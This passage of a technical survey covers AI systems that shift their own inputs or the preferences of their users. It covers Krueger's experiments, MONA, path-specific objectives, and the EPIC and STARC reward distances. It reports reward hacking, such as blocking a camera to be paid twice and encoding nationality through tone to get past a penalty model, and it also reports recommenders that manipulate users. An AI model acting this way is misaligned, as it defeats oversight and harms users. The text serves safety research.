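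Two control experiments separated these explanations. In the first, the outer loop maximized the summed reward over the last T steps instead of copying agents. Cooperation appeared only if T was greater than 1, as expected if the longer horizon was responsible. The second isolated the correlation by removing the outer loop and using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. With a discount of 0, this estimate is the average reward received for that action. The agent chose at random 10% of the time and otherwise took the action with the higher estimate.

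If the agent's previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection whatever it did now, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −½, so the agent would defect. But an agent that mostly repeats its previous move usually cooperates after cooperating, which gives 0, and defects after defecting, which gives −½. Its reward estimates for the two moves can then stay close together. Whenever the estimate for defection rises above the one for cooperation, the agent starts defecting, and every defection after the first gives −½ and lowers the estimate for defection again. In three of the five runs shown in the paper's main text, the agent kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time.

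That result depended on the agent's starting conditions. The agent began with an invented memory of defecting after a defection, and it started in the state that follows cooperation. Without these conditions it always learned to defect, and even with them only 10 of 30 runs failed. The experiment shows that a discount of 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behavior, but it gives little evidence of how often such failures occur.

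### The news recommender

The third experiment simulates ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Showing an article always increases that user type's interest in its topic. It also makes users of that type more likely to return, in proportion to how much they liked the topic. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues compared 20 ordinary learners with 20 learners under population-based training, which selected for accuracy every ten steps, and repeated the comparison in 20 trials.

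Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

In this simulation, a more accurate recommender shows users more of what they like, which changes them whether or not anything selects for the change. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared the amount of shift at equal accuracy. Population-based training produced less shift than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more above it, which suggests that a learner has to predict fairly well before selection can favor it for making users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues programmed the users' response into the simulation, so the results are not evidence about real audiences. The results also depend on loyalty changing faster than interests and on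 a roughly even mix of users at the start.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping to stop learners from benefiting from the changes they cause. The method trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to the next copy at every step. If N is larger than the interval T between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round.

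With swapping, an agent that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma still loses ½, but the bonus of 1 goes to whichever agent arrives next. Cooperation then lowers an agent's score relative to its rivals, so selection stops favoring it. The same reasoning applies to the prediction test, where the next program receives the easier target. In both tests, swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without meta-learning, although with ten learners and T = 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping eliminated the Q-learning failures.

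In the recommender simulation, swapping did not significantly affect the rate or extent of shift under population-based training. The copies start with the same users, but the recommenders shape users' tastes differently in each copy, so the best policy in one may be a poor one in the next. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* and found that swapping initially slowed learning, and therefore the change in preferences. Later, it made the recommenders more accurate and produced more change than using no remedy. They add that learners eventually return to each copy, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

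These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used tiny models, and hardly anyone would infer the behavior of a current language model from them. Their lasting contribution is the observation that the performance measure does not determine which means of improving performance a system will learn to use. Later work has taken this up in two ways, by asking which training methods hide the incentive and by designing objectives that leave it out. (In November 2023 a post on the forum LessWrong also applied the unit test to language models.)

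### Predictors that steer what they predict

In Abram Demski's story "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic" (October 2019), a machine built only to make predictions comes to steer the events it predicts. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* lists the story among discussions of predictions that change their own chance of coming true. Although self-fulfilling predictions are hard to fault because they are true, King and Mertens (2023) argue in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* that people are right to be suspicious of them, and that automation makes the problems with them worse.

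A predictor can steer events because steering makes its task easier, as in the earlier example of the optimal coin forecast. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* suggests that a question-answering system might also manipulate its users into asking easy questions, or simplify the part of the world they ask about. A predictor can also steer events without gaining anything, as in the earlier bank example, where the starting forecast alone determined whether the risk of a run ended up high or low.

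*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, a reply in the debate about the parable, suggests that users ask what will happen in a hypothetical world that leaves out the influence of powerful predictors, and then ask separately what would follow if they took a particular action. This removes the loop from the question, but nobody can check the answer directly against what happens, because it is a prediction about a world that will not exist.

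Another proposal is to make the system myopic, or short-sighted. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a post about large language models, distinguishes several meanings of the word. A myopic system might not think about the future at all, place no value on future success, or choose its outputs without regard to their effects. The post calls the last property consequence-blindness, which is the one that matters for self-caused shift.

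Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a large body of existing text. This training encourages them to think ahead, because predicting a chess move requires some idea of the reply. It also encourages them to prepare for later words. In a transformer, the usual architecture, later predictions draw on the calculations made for earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier calculations to be useful later. The post reports informal experiments in which blocking these adjustments hurt performance only slightly in a model with 117 million parameters but more in larger ones, up to 1.5 billion. It gives no figures and warns against treating this as strong evidence.

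Training a language model to predict the next word is consequence-blind if people wrote the text, because the model's guesses don't change the words that follow. Training therefore doesn't reward guesses that would make the rest of the document easier to predict. In use, the model's output becomes part of its input, so its guesses do affect what follows, but this training has never rewarded it for exploiting that.

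The argument weakens when the training text includes the output of language models, because the text then depends partly on behavior like the model's own. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where an agent's earlier actions determine the situations in which it earns later rewards. And even if training rewards only myopic behavior, Demski's earlier post *Partial Agency* notes that a learned optimizer could give myopic answers on the training set while having less myopic values.

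### Removing a path from the causal diagram

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt change the objective instead of relying on the training method to hide the incentive. They analyze incentives with causal influence diagrams, which represent the agent's decision, the things that decision affects and the agent's reward as points connected by arrows.

In a simplified diagram of the recommender, one arrow runs from the recommendation to the click that earns the reward. A second route runs from the recommendation to the user's preferences and then to later clicks. The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the preferences because a path leads from its decision through them to its reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the idea in terms of whether it would matter to the agent to choose how its decision influenced the preferences, separately from all its other effects. If the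 path did not exist, that choice would not matter to the agent.

The designers cannot remove the arrows from the world, since recommendations really do affect people. But they can remove one from the calculation that scores the agent's actions. Call the part of the world that the agent should not use as a means the delicate state, Z. The path-specific objective scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

the return from taking a if Z developed as it would have under a default action ā. In the recommender, this means scoring each recommendation as though the user's preferences had followed the course they would have taken anyway. Making users more predictable then earns the system nothing.

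Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. If the person's position is the delicate state and the default is that they stay where they are, the agent evaluates the short path as still blocked even after a push, so it takes the long path. If the person fell in for some other reason, the agent would take the short path, so it still responds to changes it didn't cause.

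Farquhar, Carey and Everitt reran the news recommender with three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed by default. All three reduced the change in preferences by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They deliberately let the mix of users keep changing as before, because they regarded winning loyal users through good service as legitimate.

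The practical difficulty is finding Z_ā. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot generally identify path-specific effects, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is partly a moral choice. Still, this choice may be easier than writing a reward function for what people ought to prefer.

### Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval

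Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach to the same problem in reinforcement learning. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent learns to maximize its current reward plus all the rewards it expects later. A MONA agent learns to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for action a in situation s, and r_A is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can thus learn to work toward distant goals, but only by steps whose value the overseer can foresee. The paper proves, again from the paths in a causal diagram, that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later situations or later rewards. It does have one on the overseer's current judgment, so it may still gain by making a bad action look good.

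One experiment is close to a minimal case of an agent shaping its own inputs. The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application based only on the rewritten text. In the artificial data, the correct decision matches the applicant's nationality every time but the sign of their cash flow only 70% of the time. A second model penalizes any reference to nationality in the rewritten text.

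Models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, although their penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. Given identical finances, they wrote a favorable summary for a Welsh applicant and a doubtful one for an English applicant. When the experimenters changed only the stated nationality, the score fell sharply. Under MONA, the model received the same rewards at each step, but the success of the final decision did not affect how it learned to write the summary. Its score was about the best possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made little difference.

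In a grid-world experiment, the agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If it blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the results released with the original code. After training with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent exploited the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. After training with MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

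In that comparison, the overseer's judgment was exact. Heath also trained approval models from examples, as developers would have to do in practice. With the best of these, the agent never exploited the camera but behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. Heath attributes the poor result to incomplete learning, since the agents trained for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million in the original. The pilot therefore does not show how well learned approval would work with full training.

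MONA also requires that the overseer's approval not depend on actual outcomes. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested an overseer that had a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and approved of the summary if the result was good. The trained model learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy, and the exploitation returned, because judging the summary by its result restored the incentive that MONA was meant to remove.

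### The three agents without the incentive

We can apply this to the three agents from the introduction by treating an agent's situation, O or N, as the delicate state and staying in O as the default. Each agent then scores a switch as though it would still receive O's learned payoff of 1 per step. Switching and staying therefore score the same, so whether an agent switches depends on how it breaks ties.

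| Agent | Regret with the incentive | Incentive removed, ties favor staying | Incentive removed, ties broken by a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If ties favor staying, all three agents remain in O. This removes agent 1's entire loss, since its only reason to enter N was the mistaken learned payoff there. Agent 2's loss is unchanged, because it already avoided N due to its own mistaken learned payoff. Even if developers corrected that payoff to the true value of 5, agent 2 would stay in O, because the objective ignores any gain from moving.

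The example also shows that the incentive has to be removed from the learned objective, because that is where it comes from. N was closed during training, so training never rewarded agent 1 for switching, and the incentive takes effect only once N opens. Neither context swapping nor an ordinary myopic training signal would have helped, because both work by controlling what training rewards. The result in the table requires the learned objective to leave out gains from moving, and designers who could reliably control that would already have solved much of the inner alignment problem.

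### Useful changes forgone

Agent 2's loss is an example of a general drawback. A system with no incentive to change its inputs will also pass up changes that people want, such as the braking that the introduction's collision alarm is meant to cause.

Path-specific objectives reduce this drawback by protecting only part of the state. MONA reduces it by letting an overseer approve useful changes. In the example, an overseer who knew the base payoffs would approve of agent 2's move to N and disapprove of agent 1's, and both regrets would be zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove more generally that a MONA agent is optimal if the approval equals the expected value of the next situation under an optimal policy. But the overseer has to know what N is worth without seeing the outcome, and agent 2's evaluators lacked that knowledge.

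With a realistic overseer, the agent gives up strategies that nobody would have recognized as good. The paper's example is AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, which top players at first took for a mistake. The paper presents such losses as a possible tradeoff for avoiding harmful strategies that nobody would have recognized as bad. It did not recommend accepting that tradeoff for the systems of 2025 because the harm they could do was limited, so the advice does not automatically apply to more capable systems.

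### Shifts that happen without an incentive

Removing an incentive does not prevent the behavior. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to keep them fixed. They often prefer that an agent have no incentive to change them, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument. But an agent with no incentive to keep preferences fixed can still cause harmful side effects. In the table, an indifferent agent that flips a coin enters N half the time, which raises agent 3's expected regret from 0 to 10.

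The ice-cream example has the same weakness. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt let the path-specific agent act at random a tenth of the time. It then occasionally pushes the person by accident and takes the short path once the way is clear. This raises its average return from 1 to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 per push, the average falls to 0.9, still much better than the ordinary agent's −1.

The method is safe only where the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. A puzzle box, for example, opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a hammer. The simulated readers' preferences are not stable in this way. Even a recommender that chose articles completely at random changed them somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing the same topics. Such effects also may not cancel out over many users.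 If the articles that people find most interesting also tend to radicalize them, a system that only tries to interest its readers will push them in one direction.

MONA has a similar gap. An agent may take a step because it looks good in itself, and that step may happen to set up a reward exploit that the agent can complete in one more step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think this is highly unlikely in practice and much less dangerous than an agent searching for such opportunities, but they could not prove a general guarantee against it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt likewise know of no general way to prove that unmotivated shifts are harmless, and evaluators have to establish this for each environment. They therefore still have to find out which situations the system brings about, even when it has no incentive to do so.

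## Comparing objectives without reference to a distribution

All the approaches so far require the evaluator to find out which situations a system will bring about. Another view treats alignment as a property of the objective itself. An agent's goals lead it into certain situations, but an evaluator who knew the goals could judge them without first working out what those situations are. The evaluator would compare the learned objective L directly with the base objective B, so the definition of alignment would not refer to a distribution.

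### Shift as a consequence of skills and goals

Richard Ngo, who distinguished easily changed goals from robust ones, has argued in an online discussion that distribution shift is not the core of what people fear from advanced AI. A model could stay in the same environment throughout training and become more intelligent until it realizes that it could turn against its developers. He also gives the example of humans, who were still in their ancestral environment when they developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species. They later used those skills and goals to change that environment, so the shift was a result of them. Ngo adds that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept of distribution shift does little to narrow down the problem.

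He seems right about the order of causes when an agent brings about the shift, but external shifts are different. In the three-agent example, agent 1's mistaken value for N does no harm until something other than the agent opens N. The argument also needs an account of what a goal is.

In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo defines a policy's goals as internal representations of features of outcomes, stored in the network's weights, that correlate strongly with the policy's estimates of how valuable those outcomes are. A final goal keeps this correlation when one controls for other features, while an instrumental goal loses most of it. For example, a delivery robot might represent both whether the parcel has arrived and whether its battery is charged. If the charge makes little difference to its value estimates for outcomes where the parcel has arrived, charging is an instrumental goal. A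 policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with human preferences, and a policy without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned.

This definition compares goals with human preferences instead of the base objective, so it combines the inner and outer alignment problems. It also relies on correlation, so it still depends on a distribution, now one over outcomes. In the introduction's red-door mazes, reaching a door correlates perfectly with reaching something red, but the correlation is no longer perfect once some doors are blue. To avoid this dependence, an evaluator has to compare two objectives everywhere, while ignoring differences that could never affect a choice.

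### Rewards that differ in size but rank policies alike

The simplest comparison subtracts one reward function from the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that the size of the difference can be very misleading. Multiplying every reward by a million produces a function that is far from the original but ranks all policies in the same order. Conversely, if ε is tiny, εR and −εR are almost equal but rank policies in opposite orders, unless R is constant.

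Potential shaping is a less obvious change that leaves the ranking intact. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a long run, the additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each potential after the first appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, while discounting shrinks the last term to zero. The remaining term depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. With γ close to 1, a robot that receives a bonus for each step toward its charger loses about the same amount for each step away, so it can't gain by walking back and forth.

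Changing how reward is divided among an action's possible next states is also harmless if the expected reward stays the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other has the same expected value as a reward of 1 in both. Skalse and colleagues call this change S′-redistribution. They use a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

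### EPIC and its coverage distribution

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed a distance between reward functions that ignores scaling and shaping. They wanted to evaluate learned reward functions without training a policy on each one and watching it, because a policy's behavior can hide an error in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favorite.

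Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first converts each reward function to a canonical form,

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where the evaluator draws the states S and S′ and the action A at random. The extra terms cancel any potential, so every shaped version of R has the same canonical form. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical forms over a coverage distribution D of transitions, which the evaluator also chooses. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect correlation and 1 for perfect opposition.

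Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on the base-objective regret of a policy that is optimal for L:

regret ≤ 16K‖B‖/(1 − γ) × EPIC(B, L).

Here ‖B‖ is the overall size of the base reward. K must be large enough that, for every transition, K times its probability under D is at least the probability that an optimal policy for B or L makes that transition at any given time. If an optimal policy ever makes a transition that has zero probability under D, no finite K exists and the bound gives no information. A uniform D avoids this when there are finitely many states and actions, but K can then be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

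They built a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. In their task, an agent has to go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table gives the distance of several rewards from the true one, multiplied by 1,000, and the true return of agents trained on each.

| Reward used in training | Distance, random policy's data | Distance, expert's data | Distance, mixed data | True return |
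|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's data, Mirage's measured distance from the true reward is 0.05, the same as the true reward's distance from itself, so the 0.05 is just estimation error. On the random policy's data, Mirage looks better than either learned reward. But an agent that optimizes Mirage heads for the one place where Mirage is wrong. Only the mixed data exposed the problem, because it combined expert moves, which took the agent around the wall, with random moves, which made it stray from the goal. The learned rewards kept the same order under all three distributions, so EPIC is not always this sensitive to the choice of distribution. A reward model could still have a flaw like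 Mirage's that nobody introduced deliberately or knows to look for.

Another problem with the canonical form is that EPIC draws states independently, so it may evaluate a learned reward on transitions that can't occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate.

### STARC's regret guarantee

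STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) uses the environment's own transition rules. One version of its canonical form is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where S′ is the state that actually follows from a in s, and V is the expected return under R of some fixed policy. STARC then divides each canonical reward by its size and measures the distance d between the results. The distance is zero if and only if the two reward functions rank all policies in the environment alike.

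Let J_B(π) and J_L(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two objectives. Skalse and colleagues prove that some constant U exists such that, for any B and L and any policies with J_L(π₂) ≥ J_L(π₁),

J_B(π₁) − J_B(π₂) ≤ U × (max J_B − min J_B) × d(B, L).

Suppose developers replace π₁ with π₂ because π₂ scores higher under the learned objective. The left side is the resulting loss under the base objective. The bracket is the gap between the best and worst possible base returns, so the theorem limits the loss as a fraction of that gap. A matching lower bound also holds. For another constant, there is always some pair of policies for which the loss is at least that constant times the same product of gap and distance. A small distance is therefore necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret.

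Suppose the standardized rewards differ by at most g on any transition. For every policy, the two returns then differ by at most g/(1 − γ). If π₂ has the higher return under one reward, π₁'s return under the other can exceed π₂'s by at most 2g/(1 − γ). The bound doesn't need a data distribution because g is the largest gap on any transition, not an average, so it holds wherever π₂ takes the agent.

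The guarantee thus covers every distribution of situations that a policy could produce in the environment, which is what self-caused shift requires. It assumes that the states, actions, transition rules, distribution of starting states and discount factor stay fixed. The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that every state is reachable. If someone changes the transition rules from outside, both U and the distance may change.

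A guarantee for all transition rules would be better still. Scaling and potential shaping do preserve the optimal policies under any transition rules, but Gleave and colleagues note that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies have the same return, so even opposite objectives cause no regret.

Over 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. In a continuous simulation, Skalse and colleagues had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimate was 0.90 for a reward and its own shaped version, although the true distance is 0, and 1.71 for a reward and its exact opposite. The estimates ranked the two pairs correctly, but their values were inaccurate. Sampling also requires choosing which transitions to sample,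 so a distribution is still involved in practice, even though the definition avoids one.

### How a small average error leads to high regret

Evaluators usually know the average gap between two objectives on some data, but seldom the largest gap. Suppose N had sometimes been open during training, so that one step in a thousand took place there. Agent 1's learned payoff is wrong by 3 in N and correct in O, so its average error during training is 0.003 per step. After training, the agent spends all its time in N, and the average error rises to 3.

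If a policy visits each situation at most K times as often as it appears in the training data, its average error is at most K times the training error. Here K is 1,000 and the average error reaches that limit. The objective hasn't changed, but optimizing it leads the agent to the situations where the error occurs.

Optimization leads an agent to situations that its objective overrates and away from those it underrates, so overrating errors become more common in its data and underrating errors become rarer. Agent 2's average error would fall to zero after training even though it loses 40. Only overrating produces the familiar pattern in which an objective looks good on old data and fails on new data.

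Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this pattern to define reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions of some base policy. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's. For example, average vehicle speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they normally do. In simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model on human feedback, the correlation broke down once a policy optimized the proxy, and the true return fell below the base policy's.

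They propose penalizing a policy for visiting situations and taking actions more or less often than the base policy does. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the strength of this penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation and r is its correlation with the true reward, both measured on the base policy's data. The policy must therefore stay closer to the base policy when the proxy is less reliable. This method has a provable lower bound on the improvement in true return, but it works by keeping the agent near a chosen distribution.

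High accuracy on held-out data doesn't prevent the problem either. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward models that predicted more than 99% of held-out preferences correctly but still sometimes produced poor policies. In the tasks that first showed the problem, the learned reward consistently rated the poor policies above policies trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward and not from poor optimization.

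Gleave and colleagues' maze experiments show that a learned reward may work in only a narrow range of situations. They learned two of their reward functions with a method that trains a reward and a policy together. Those policies earned −5.43 and −5.05, about as much as an agent trained on the true reward, but new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned −27.3 and −30.7. The rewards were good enough for the situations their own policies visited, but a new policy passed through other situations while it was learning. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call such cases relearning failures and recommend testing learned rewards by training new policies on them.

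### Overoptimized reward models

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. Because the reward model is part of the training signal, its errors are a problem of outer alignment rather than a gap between the base and learned objectives. They are still useful evidence here because the same kind of error arises when a system optimizes any objective that matches another only on some data.

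In 2023 Gao and colleagues trained a language model to score well on a reward model and measured how true quality changed as the model moved away from its starting point. They used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgment. Quality rose and then fell, while the score from the reward model used in training kept rising.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with a newer kind of training signal, in which a language model grades answers against a list of criteria. The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge both graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult health questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger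 judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The test questions stayed the same throughout, so changes in the model's answers caused the decline.

The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias wouldn't make its scores fall, but its errors might change as the answers change. Yang and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge wrongly accepted and at the answers, and concluded that the model had learned template-like shortcuts. Randomly removing some criteria at each step made these shortcuts less reliable. With about half the criteria removed, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 to 16.4 points, so most of the decline remained.

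More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

√min(log M, κ),

where M is the number of comparisons between answers used to train the reward model, and κ is the allowed divergence of the optimized model from the original. Once κ exceeds about log M, further optimization has no more information to draw on and risks making the model worse. Each additional unit of κ therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. In their largest experiment M rose from 600 to 300,000, which by this formula raises the limit by only about 40%.

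The formula's derivation assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent random numbers, and the experiments used a large reward model instead of people. For the smallest reward model tested, a plain logarithm fitted the results almost as well. The finding that returns diminish sharply therefore seems more reliable than the exact formula. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) similarly reports that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimization, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

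An inaccurate reward model does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong, but it still ranks answers correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

### The three agents compared by their objectives

In the three-agent example, an evaluator who knew both objectives could compare the return from staying in O with the return from switching to N without considering where each agent goes.

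| Agent | Base return: stay / switch | Learned return: stay / switch | Objectives numerically equal? | Same ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / −10 | 10 / 20 | No | No |
| 2 | 10 / 50 | 10 / 0 | No | No |
| 3 | 10 / −10 | 10 / 0 | No | Yes |

All three agents fail the test of numerical equality, because every learned objective differs from the base objective on N. Agents 1 and 2 also fail the test of equal ranking, but agent 3 passes it, and these results match those based on regret. For agent 3, the base payoff is always twice the learned payoff, minus 1. Doubling the payoffs preserves the ranking of policies, including those that switch at random. Subtracting 1 per step also preserves it, because every run lasts ten steps and so every return falls by 10.

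Agent 2 fails here, although it had passed the test for disagreement on the distribution it produces.

Whether agent 3 passes still depends on the available choices. In this example, P, the third situation from the discussion of choosing environments, has a payoff of 3 under both objectives. The agent chooses between ten steps in O and a lottery that places it for ten steps in P with probability 0.4 and otherwise in N. Agent 3 prefers the lottery because it expects 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.2 per step. Under the base objective, the lottery is worth only 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 per step, compared with 1 for O, so agent 3 loses an expected 4 over ten steps. Its error about N was harmless when O was the only alternative, but with P available, the two objectives no longer rank all policies alike.

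Requiring an agent to rank options exactly as the user does can also be too strict. An agent that ranks A first, C second and B last does what the user wants as long as A remains reachable, even though it has B and C in the wrong order. Requiring the full ranking to match protects the user if A becomes unreachable, but it may reject a system for how it ranks options it will never have reason to choose. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive measures.

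### Finding out what the objective is

EPIC and STARC assume that the evaluator can calculate both rewards for any transition. This holds for a reward model, a network that returns a score for any input. An agent's learned objective is usually not a separate function like this, so the evaluator has to infer it from behavior or find it inside the agent's network.

Inferring objectives from behavior makes the comparison depend on a distribution again. Since a constant objective fits any behavior, the evaluator needs assumptions about which objectives are plausible. According to Gleave and colleagues, any method that treats a reward as a black box has predictive power only for transitions visited during testing, so tests in O could not tell the three agents apart. Exposing an agent to every possible environment, as Harris proposes, would remove this limitation, but nobody can do it. Ngo adds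 that a policy with misaligned final goals might earn as much reward in training as an aligned one by acting deceptively.

Ngo's definition suggests looking inside the network instead. He cites an agent trained to play capture the flag in the video game Quake III. Researchers found neurons in it that respond when the agent's own flag is taken or when a teammate holds a flag. He argues that it would be strange if the agent didn't somehow treat a teammate holding a flag as the better outcome, but he accepts that nobody knew exactly how these representations influenced its behavior. A researcher who finds a representation of an outcome still has to show that it works as a goal. The obvious way is to check how it relates to the agent's value estimates and choices across many situations, and someone has to choose those situations. A network may also contain more than one candidate goal, as the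 CoinRun agents did.

Researchers with access to the network could still learn something that they can't learn by watching the agent. If they could locate the part that values situations, they could give it a description of N without letting the agent go there, and might then read off learned payoffs of 2, 0 and 0 for agents 1, 2 and 3. They would still need the base payoffs for comparison. They could calculate these if B were a formula that covered N, but if B stood for human judgments, people would have to judge a situation that nobody had yet seen.

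## When the agent also changes what people want

The approaches so far compare a system with a base objective B that stays the same whatever the system does. If B stands for human judgments, an agent can change B by changing the people who judge. The learned objective might then come to match B because people's judgments have shifted toward the learned objective.

In the three-agent example, people value each step in O at 1 and each step in N at −1 in the task that agents 1 and 3 face. Suppose the first step in N changes people so that they value every later step there at 2. The returns then depend on whether people's judgments from before or after the change count.

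| Judgments used | Return from staying in O | Return from switching to N | Regret of agent 1 | Regret of agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent acts | 10 | −10 | 20 | 0 |
| At each step | 10 | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| After the last step | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Agent 1 switches to N and agent 3 stays in O. By people's original judgments, agent 1 fails and agent 3 passes, as before, but their later judgments reverse both results. Agent 1's learned payoff in N is also 2, so an evaluator who arrived after the first step would find no disagreement between the agent's learned objective and what people want.

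### A decision process with changing rewards

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to such cases. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process has five elements:

- a set of states s of the outside world;
- a set of cognitive states θ of the person, covering whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods;
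- a set of actions a;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probabilities of the next state and the next cognitive state;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each cognitive state.

Each cognitive state θ has a reward function R_θ that assigns a reward to every transition, including those that would happen while the person was in a different cognitive state. The model can therefore represent what someone now thinks of a future in which they are manipulated and happy about it. A process is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under the reward functions of all the cognitive states the person could reach.

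In one of the paper's examples, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. His payoffs are:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

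Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but Bob the conspiracy theorist always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

An evaluator could treat Bob's cognitive state as part of the environment's state, but would still have to decide which payoffs count. The difficulty lies in choosing a rule for scoring whole runs. Carroll and colleagues prove that, once a rule is chosen, the problem reduces to an ordinary decision process whose state records the history so far.

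### Eight rules for whose preferences count

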